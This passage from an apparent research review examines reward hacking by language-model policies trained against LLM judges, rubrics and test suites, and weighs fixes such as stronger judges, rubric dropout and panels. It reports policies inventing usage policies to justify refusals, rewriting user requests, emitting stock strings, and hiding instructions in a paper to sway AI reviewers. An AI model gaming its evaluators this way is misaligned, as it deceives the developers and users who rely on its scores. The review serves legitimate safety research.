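| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions, tone | never | – |
| Medical, format | never | – |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature accompanied successful answers during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. For example, if 20 per cent of successful answers and 30 per cent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.20/0.80)/(0.30/0.70), or 0.58.

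Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a judge's preference for a feature sooner when the feature tends to appear in good answers, because training then reinforces the feature along with the quality. This resembles the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues described. However, none of the ratios is far above 1, so the evidence mainly shows that features typical of poor answers take longer to spread.

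The pattern also fails when the size of the bonus changes. With a bonus of 0.3, the phrase in medical answers had a lower odds ratio than the three-part format in the instruction tasks (0.79 versus 0.88), but the policy exploited it earlier, at step 133 instead of 316. The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. This contradicts the paper's statement that the relationship holds for every bonus size. Something else must also matter, and an obvious candidate is how often the policy initially produces the feature, which the odds ratio does not measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that two of the eight preferences went unexploited because they were rare.

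Once a policy has found a feature that the judge prefers, the feature seems to spread faster if the policy can produce it easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time with words, tone and self-praise, but only 66 per cent of the time with the three-part format. In training, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20 to 30 per cent of outputs, whatever the bonus, while the phrase in medical answers went from 20 to 60 per cent in 30 steps or fewer.

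Exploiting a surface feature made the policy learn less, and how much less depended on the feature. On a test of medical answers, the original model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted preference scored 47.4. Policies that exploited tone or words still improved slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4 respectively, while the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1.

### Detecting exploitation from the outputs

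CHERRL's known onset dates can also be used to test detectors. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that receives the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores from a training run, but not the separate rubric scores. It compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a feature that may have spread, uses short programs to measure how often the feature appears, and searches the intermediate steps for the point where its frequency rose sharply.

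Across the six exploited runs, the best version of the agent missed the onset by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 for the best general-purpose coding agent. A simpler monitor, which read three outputs at each of 16 fixed points without comparing them over time, raised no alarm in three of the runs.

The agent can succeed despite the limits that Moya and colleagues proved for training records because it has outside knowledge of what a suspicious habit looks like. But every run in the test contained an exploited preference, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The planted features were also conspicuous and repetitive, whereas convincing errors that vary between questions would leave no single phrase to count.

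### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A policy can exploit only a flaw that it happens to trigger, so a list of the judge's weaknesses does not reveal which one will cause trouble. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying again by the number of responses per training step gives the pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded responses to expect in each early step:

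exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × false-positive rate

In one run, the policy wrote 256 responses per step, and two response patterns competed for approval by the judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. One was a claim of authority: "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The other was a reference to a proof that the response didn't give: "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems".

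| Pattern | Share of responses, per cent | False-positive rate, per cent | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13 | 61 | 3.33 |
| Missing proof | 0.59 | 90 | 1.35 |

For the claim of authority, the calculation is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. The policy exploited this feature first, at step 60, within the range of 44 to 153 that the researchers had recorded before training. Someone who tested only the judge would have expected the policy to exploit the missing proof first, because the judge accepts it more often.

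In the main study's 36 runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained with GRPO on mathematics problems against seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Choosing a pattern by the judge's false-positive rate alone gave the right one in 6 of those runs, and choosing by the policy's own habits alone did so in 2.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how well it resisted exploitation. A judge fine-tuned to check mathematics was 97.9 per cent accurate on ordinary answers, compared with 93.3 per cent for the original model. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" as an answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original model.

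Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. This may be because GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. In the researchers' version of the formula, each accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of √(7(1−p)/(8p)), where p is the share accepted. That is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20 per cent, but only 0.7 when it accepts 64 per cent. These rates are close to the exploitable judges' acceptance rates early in training on hard and easy problems, respectively. Training also discourages a trick overall if it succeeds less often than the policy's average answer, and that average success rate is much higher on easy problems.

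Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but the policy may later switch to another. Once most responses in a group use one pattern, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can score above average. In four runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate of a pair, and in three of them the other pattern had taken over by step 300. Blocking individual patterns gave little protection. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the first exploited pattern, the policy turned to another one only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

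The main limitation is that the researchers had to introduce the patterns themselves. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy matched any of the 14 patterns, so their combined exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted them all. The lowest exposure at which the policy exploited a pattern in the main runs was 1.92. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on examples containing the strings. These examples made up about a quarter of the data in most runs. In six later runs they reduced the share to between 3 and 3.8 per cent, and exposure still predicted the first exploit in all six. In three runs without planted strings, the policy exploited none of the patterns in 300 steps.

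The study therefore predicts which of several known tricks will spread once a policy uses them, but not how a policy comes to use them. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed shows that a trick doesn't always have to be planted. "Thought process:" is a natural way to begin a solution, so their policy may only have had to learn to stop after writing it.

### Persuading a judge or breaking it

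An accepted error is evidence of persuasion only if the output gives a reader some reason, however poor, to believe it. Empty answers, such as a colon, give no reason. The judge that accepted them for grade-school problems stopped doing so when Zhao and colleagues removed the question, which suggests that persuasion did not explain the earlier acceptances. Both their experiment and the run in which brackets and tags raised the judge's scores show a classifier failing on unusual inputs.

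The results from Lyu and colleagues also show a broken classifier, although the claims of authority and missing proofs they tested look more like persuasion. The judges had the correct answer and only needed to compare it with the response. A person with the same answer key would see at once that the response contained no answer to compare.

CHERRL doesn't show persuasion, even in the self-praise runs, because the second judge gave a fixed bonus whenever it detected the feature, whether or not the praise was believable. The experiment provides evidence about how a policy finds and exploits a preference, but not about which preferences real judges have.

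Length, organization and tidy code are more likely to persuade people, who also take them as signs of quality. But the evidence that training exploits these features is less controlled. Wahi's system, for example, rewrote prompts instead of training a policy. Wen and colleagues' study is stronger evidence of persuasion, because its human evaluators ran their own tests on the programs and still approved more of the wrong ones.

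A developer can catch a policy that answers every question with "Thought Process:" by reading a handful of outputs. Wrong answers that persuade the judge are harder to notice because they may persuade the developer as well.

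## Whether a stronger judge or a detailed rubric prevents it

If a policy exploits its judge, the obvious remedy is a better judge. Training can reinforce only the errors that the judge accepts, so a judge that accepts fewer errors gives training fewer to reinforce. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict can check an answer's steps as well as its appearance, and a detailed rubric makes the score depend less on the judge's overall impression.

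A stronger judge improves the result in the three-output example. The rarely correct policy ended training 64 per cent correct with a judge that accepted 80 per cent of convincing errors. It would end 98 per cent correct if the judge accepted only 40 per cent of them. This assumes that the better judge has no other weakness that training could exploit.

### Accuracy and exploitability

Lyu and colleagues included one judge, xVerify, that the policy never exploited. xVerify has half a billion parameters and accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 0.4 per cent of problems. The policy did exploit Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about fourteen times as large.

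The judge's false-positive rate on each string predicted exploitation with a score of 0.937, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Low accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, so the policy exploited the more accurate judges somewhat more often. A lower false-positive rate therefore helps if the developer measures it on the outputs the policy will produce during training. Developers can do this for 14 known strings, but they can't list every persuasive error in advance.

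### Reasoning before the verdict

Liu and colleagues tested the effects of a judge's size and reasoning on requests that have no answer key. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate it. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's.

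Policies trained against non-reasoning judges learned to hack them regardless of the judge's size. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their reference scores rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later. KL penalties with β between 0.001 and 0.1 did not prevent the hacking, and neither did giving the 14B judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request.

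Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges ended with high scores from both the training judge and the reference judge. The judges' agreement with the reference, on a scale where 100 is perfect, would not have predicted this difference:

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policies' final reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
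| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | high |

The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the reference more closely than any other judge in the table, but policies still hacked it. Judging by the scores alone, reasoning looks like the solution if the judge learns it from a stronger model.

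### Outputs that deceived the reference judge

The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge appears to have learned to persuade the judge instead of answering the request. When asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that the platform did not allow it to write text. It then added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented usage policy that banned what the user had requested. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the model's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

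The reference judge gave the refusal 9 out of 9. Its written reasoning treated the invented policy as real and concluded that the refusal was correct. It had instructions to look for content crafted to win a high score and to rate such answers very poorly. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still missed it.

A person can see that the user asked for a harmless essay and did not get one, so the reference judge was wrong to give the response a high score. That score is not evidence that the policy improved. Comparing the training reward with a reference score exposes hacking only when the two judges make different mistakes. Here both scores rose together, so the gap that usually signals hacking never appeared.

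The trick may have also worked on the reference judge because the small judges had learned to copy its reasoning and probably picked up some of its weaknesses. A policy that exploited those weaknesses in a small judge could then exploit them in the reference judge. The results for judges trained on scores alone fit this explanation, since the policies trained against them found tricks that did not work on the reference judge.

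The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user requests, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. On the benchmark's harder technical requests, the policy scored only 39.1 per cent.

A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the technical requests. It rewrote the user's request to include extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's requirements and marked the other answer down for missing them.

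Both judges that were fooled are OpenAI models from 2025, so these particular tricks may not work on newer or unrelated models. Policies that started from Qwen models also scored lower on Arena-Hard. But the experiment shows that a policy with 8 billion parameters can learn to produce outputs that exploit a weakness in a much larger judge without training against that judge.

The finding also makes the evidence on reasoning effort harder to interpret. Policies scored higher with the reference judge when their training judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per verdict than when it wrote about 40. Because the reference judge can be so badly wrong, we can't tell from these scores whether the training judge's longer reasoning led to better answers or only to tricks that more easily fool the reference judge too.

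### Measuring a judge's mistakes criterion by criterion

Rubrics replace one broad judgment with many narrow ones, so researchers can locate a judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their reference). Every 25 training steps, the panel of three newer models graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics.

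To separate improvement from exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel members reject the criterion with weight 3, and at least one member accepts each of the other two, the exploitation rate is 3/10. Requiring unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative. Unlike the false-positive rate, the exploitation rate is a share of the policy's latest apparent gains.

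| Exploitation rate, per cent | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | rises from 39 to 65 | between 15 and 21, no upward trend |
| Science questions | rises from 63 to 75 | between 19 and 28, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the credit the policy was newly earning. This share rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a more capable policy did not avoid the problem. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, showed the same divergence. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while the score of the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near it.

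The strong judge's steady rate doesn't necessarily mean that a fifth of the gains were hacking. A judge that errs at random will credit some criteria by accident at every checkpoint, so growth in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its level. There is also little reason to assume that the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong judge. On medical answers that human experts had marked, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did.

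A steady rate also does not guarantee that a longer run would be safe, because a short run will not reveal a trick that takes a long time to find. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7B policy for 475 steps, whereas the policies that deceived gpt-oss-120b in the other experiment made slow progress until between steps 700 and 1,000. However, the two studies' steps are not directly comparable, and scores on separate criteria may be harder to exploit than an overall score.

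### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. One model described what had gone wrong in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

- The judge gives full credit for part of a requirement (36.0 per cent). For example, the criterion asks for a drug interaction and a safe dose, and the answer gives only the interaction.
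- The judge credits something that the answer implies but never states (34.6 per cent). An answer that mentions a blood thinner might get credit for warning about bleeding.
- The judge accepts a related idea in place of the one required (29.4 per cent), such as a general mention of blood tests where the criterion names a specific test.

These mistakes arose without anyone planting a bias in the judge. The weak judge made about seven times as many as the strong one, but each kind of mistake made up nearly the same share of the total for both, and those shares hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the mistakes reflect a general difficulty in grading against rubrics. However, both judges are OpenAI models, so the similarity could also come from something those models have in common.

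All three mistakes give an answer credit for coming close to what the criterion asks for. A policy can come close by mentioning many relevant topics, which takes less knowledge than stating the required facts.

### A correct verdict on an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Suppose a medical rubric gives points for naming a drug interaction and for advising when to see a doctor. An answer that does both but also recommends a dangerous dose earns full marks, because no criterion covers the dose. A stronger judge using the same rubric would not help, because the original judge already marked each criterion correctly.

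Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this failure in the medical policy they had trained with the strong judge, comparing it with the original model on 500 prompts. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 per cent. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel preferred the trained model's answer with the rubrics but the original model's without them.

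The judges without rubrics also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain why only completeness improved. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can go wrong.

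During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5 per cent, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As it met more inclusion criteria, it also made more false claims, mainly because it made more claims overall. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the inclusion score.

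Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these are correlations. They did not change the weights and retrain, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They also trained each configuration only once, and their reference judges are models that may share errors with one another and with the training judges.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the instructions for judging without rubrics made a preference for the original model's shorter answers more likely. They included a conciseness rating and stated that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. The loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

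A stronger judge still reduced the damage. In the medical runs, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one. Rubrics that cover errors better may also help. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 per cent of their weight to errors and unwanted content, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original's. The prompts also differed, so the rubrics may not fully explain the smaller drop.

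### Varying the rubric during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria from each rubric at every step. All 16 answers to a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were still comparable. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge.

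Dropout makes rewards that depend on a single criterion less reliable. Suppose two answers are 6 points ahead of their group's average, one from a single criterion worth 6 points and the other from six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both answers keep an average lead of 3 points. But the first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, with a variance of 9, while the second's usually stays near 3, with a variance of 1.5. The noisier signal should make the model slower to learn a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

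For policies with 8 billion parameters, removing half the criteria raised the average reference score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical questions, and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions. The peak scores were similar either way, so the benefit came from a slower decline. Even with criteria removed, the science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 when all were kept. Removing 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than removing none.

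Chance could explain the smaller gains. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these dropout settings, for a 4B policy on medical questions. The two runs with dropout averaged 26.2 and 23.1, and the run without it averaged 23.2. The seven-point gain on science questions is much larger than the difference between those two dropout runs, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, so when dropout removes one copy, another can still reward a shortcut. If each of two copies has an even chance of removal, ordinary dropout removes both a quarter of the time. Block dropout, which removes similar criteria together, removes both half the time. It did better than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, although it did worse in the earlier pair of 4B medical runs.

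The researchers also tried a published method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. It did slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a late medical score of 27.0. This may be because a group's answers also differ on a criterion the policy is just learning to exploit, so the method would give that criterion more weight.

### Repairing the rubric before training

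Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for missing criteria before training begins. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect, and another confirms that the defect is real. For example, if a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, the first model might write an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. A third model revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewing model approves the change. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

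The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to pick the better of two answers in nine datasets. The repaired rubrics were right 77.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 74.0 for the best competing method and 70.1 for rubrics written in a single attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, across three policies and five scores. This is only indirect evidence against reward hacking, because the evaluator was GPT-4.1, which had also rated the invented refusals highly. The gains remained after an adjustment for length and style, but the 89.6 per cent that GPT-4.1 gave the deceptive policy had also held up after a style adjustment. A model could also introduce an error into the rubric by wrongly confirming a defect.

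### Several judges with shared errors

A panel of judges should help if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 20 per cent of wrong answers, and an answer earns the reward only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.8 per cent of wrong answers pass, but if they all accept the same wrong answers, 20 per cent still pass.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such judges are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

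effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

The panel was 72.0 per cent accurate, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. On a second, similar collection, the best member was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel. Better weighting of the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, which may exaggerate the errors, but Kohli also found about two effective votes on a test of preferences between answers.

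*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for open-weight models. Ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove their shared errors.

These studies tested panels on fixed sets of answers. Training against a panel would select more strongly for errors that all its judges miss, because a wrong answer that fools every judge gets a higher reward than one that fools only one. A panel would still block tricks that work on only one judge, such as a string that the others reject, but the invented refusals would have passed a panel of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

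### Knowing when to stop

If no available judge is safe to optimize against indefinitely, a developer can try to stop before the damage outweighs the benefit. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no other judge, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. A program then computes how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

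gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.5, and a typical token is about 0.61 times as likely without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when it can see the rubric. Once the policy starts to exploit the judge's mistakes, the gap should stop moving toward zero, because an answer can satisfy a careless judge without following the rubric.

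In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run. Using the gap to decide when to stop training had only a small practical benefit. Across three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's score, while stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 per cent.

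The gap also depends on the rubric being good. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. To notice such a decline in answer quality, a developer would need to audit true correctness or have readers judge the answers without the rubric.

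## How judge error differs from gaps in a test suite

Incomplete test suites also reward wrong outputs, because they omit inputs on which some wrong programs fail. Judge error might therefore be no different in kind from other flaws in the reward.

The argument that the two failures differ in kind has four premises:

- A suite's errors depend on which inputs it omits, while a judge's errors depend on how an output is presented.
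- The same presentation can therefore win approval on many tasks, while a gap in a suite helps only on its own task.
- More tests expose a gap, but an output that fools a judge may also fool the people who audit it.
- Developers can close gaps one at a time, but persuasion adapts to each correction.

### Sensitivity to presentation

If a programmer renames every variable in a program, rewrites the comments and changes the layout, the program still computes the same results. A test suite therefore returns the same verdict, but a judge who reads the code may reach a different one.

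Rewording an output can therefore show how much of its reward came from presentation. Gupta and Joshi describe such a test from *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which trained a policy against a model that scores each step of a solution. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43 per cent of the reward it had gained in training. If the rephrasing preserved the reasoning, that part of the gain came from wording.

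Some checkers are also sensitive to presentation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit in the same survey, tested four configurations of rule-based mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of them. But the errors were rejections of correct answers, and a policy can harmlessly avoid them by learning the expected format. Sensitivity to presentation matters more when it leads a judge to accept a wrong answer.

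In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared rules with model judges by training Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems with different scorers. In one run, a rule-based checker alone set the reward. In the others, a model judge reviewed the answers the checker rejected and could overrule it. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it.

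| Scorer | Best average accuracy, per cent | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 | reward tracks the reference score |
| Rules and a 1.5B model | 57.3 | reward tracks the reference score |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned to verify answers | 55.6 | reward surges and accuracy collapses |

Fine-tuning had made the model a better judge of ordinary answers. It recognized 62 per cent of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49. After about 450 iterations, however, the policy began to produce outputs such as a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, and the judge approved them. The rules had rejected those outputs, so the errors came from the judge.

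The fine-tuned judge also received the question, but the original model did not. This may have contributed, since Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question stopped a judge from accepting most empty answers to mathematics problems.

A scorer that reads text is not always exploitable. In another run, Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B, a model that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. The reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of the reference score throughout training. They suggest that an answer's wording can steer the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict, and that a judge that writes none is harder to steer. This may apply only when judges compare answers with a key, because in Liu and colleagues' experiment on open-ended requests, the judges that best resisted exploitation by the policies trained against them did reason.

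### Errors that work on one task or on many

People already write text meant to sway AI judges on any subject. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in published research, found instructions for language models to review a paper favourably. They were hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The same instructions could be put in any paper, whereas a wrong program that passes a test suite with gaps is usually wrong in a way that only gets past the tests for one problem.

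The most careful test of how such gaps affect training is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, who registered the main hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. The experiment had five pairs of 400-step runs. One run in each pair used the original tests for reward, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

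Reward during training was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. On 292 new problems, the policies trained on those tests were only 0.20 points less accurate than the others, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Zhang had decided beforehand that a loss below 1.5 points would count as harmless.

The share of accepted errors among rewarded programs hardly grew, from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 per cent in the last. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, then ran a longer test that trained both for 800 steps. Zhang found no growth in either case, but the longer test could have missed a modest rise in one of the models.

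The mistakes also predated training. Zhang examined 11 problems where the same wrong output kept earning reward. In 9 of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as it was during training. On the problem with the most accepted errors of this kind, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick.

The result may not extend to stronger optimization. Both groups of policies improved by less than three points on new MBPP problems, so training had not changed them much. The average may also hide some damage. On new problems whose original tests were leaky, the Qwen policies trained on the original tests ended 1.6 points behind the other Qwen policies, but the difference was reversed for one of the other two models.

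*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found growing exploitation of a checker that is also a program. The tasks describe several trains and ask for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to those same trains and compares the results with the correct directions. A model can pass by writing that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on, without finding any rule.

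To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties. A real rule still works after renaming, while a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of the same model, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. With the original checker, reward and true performance began to diverge around step 250, according to Gupta and Joshi, and the gap reached 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by step 500. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

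One trick therefore worked on many tasks, against a checker whose verdicts do not depend on style. Some models disguised the list as a rule, for instance by saying a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars. The checker accepted undisguised lists too, so the disguise did not increase the reward. Helff and colleagues suspect that training also rewards concealment, but a simpler explanation is that the models were prompted to give a rule.

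### Why shared errors spread

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible explanation for the difference between the Python and train experiments. They trained a tiny network to multiply single digits, with 64 possible questions and 100 possible answers. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer without changing the false-positive rate.

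Because the questions share the network's parameters, rewarding an answer to one question also makes it more likely on others. Let u be the share of questions on which the checker accepts a particular wrong answer, and V the policy's average pass rate. The wrong answer scores 1 − V above average where the checker accepts it and V below average where the checker rejects it. In the simplest case, the combined push is:

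u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

Suppose the policy passes 60 per cent of the time. A wrong answer that the checker accepts on 30 per cent of questions gets a push of 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6, or −0.30. If the checker accepts it on 90 per cent of questions, the push is +0.30. As the pass rate rises, an error that spread early in training can start to decline. The formula assumes that the policy gives the wrong answer equally often on every question and that all questions influence one another equally. Neither assumption holds exactly in the experiment, so the formula is only a rough guide to the direction of the push.

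| | Accepted answers that are wrong, per cent | True accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| After training, a different wrong answer for each question | 2.5 | 97.4 |
| After training, the same wrong answer for all 64 | 16.0 | 84.0 |

The last row is an average of ten runs that ended between 2 and 56 per cent, and half of them finished below the starting level. The contrast between narrow and widely shared errors is therefore more reliable than the claim that shared errors always grow. But at three times the learning rate, the shared error grew in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each question had its own parameters, the number of questions sharing an error made almost no difference.

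Li and colleagues offer their result only as a hypothesis about why earlier studies disagree, but it fits both experiments. Most gaps in the MBPP tests affected only a single problem each, while listing the trains worked throughout the benchmark. A judge that approves a stock phrase on every question also has an error shared across questions. Accepting a false argument about one passage looks more like a narrow error, unless the policy learns a habit that works on every passage, such as inventing quotations.

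This weakens the claim that an error spreads only because of presentation. An error can work on many tasks because of how the output is presented, and this is probably common, but it can also do so because a checker tests the wrong property.

### Testing again and reading again

Suppose a program fails on 1 per cent of inputs. Three tests on random inputs have a 3 per cent chance of exposing the error, 105 tests have a 65 per cent chance and 500 have more than a 99 per cent chance. But the same judge could read the program 500 times and miss the error every time, for example if it doesn't know the rule that the program breaks.

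Additional tests can also be wrong. In the main MBPP experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. Zhang's audit confirmed that only 47.6 per cent of these were wrong. Many of the others failed because the generated tests rejected correct code, used inputs the problem did not allow, or required an arbitrary convention. Separating the wrong programs from the rest took written rules and human judgment, so even in programming the more trusted score depended partly on someone reading the code.

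Zhang also asked two strong models to find the wrong programs by reading them without running them. When small models had written both programs, GPT-5.6 ranked a correct program above a wrong one about 96 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The strong models' own mistakes were much harder to spot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked its own programs correctly 62 per cent of the time, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro did so 64 per cent of the time. When the two models judged each other's programs, all scores stayed between 59 and 64 per cent, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs rather than from leniency towards a model's own work. The test covered only two models and short exercises, so the result may not hold for other models or longer programs.

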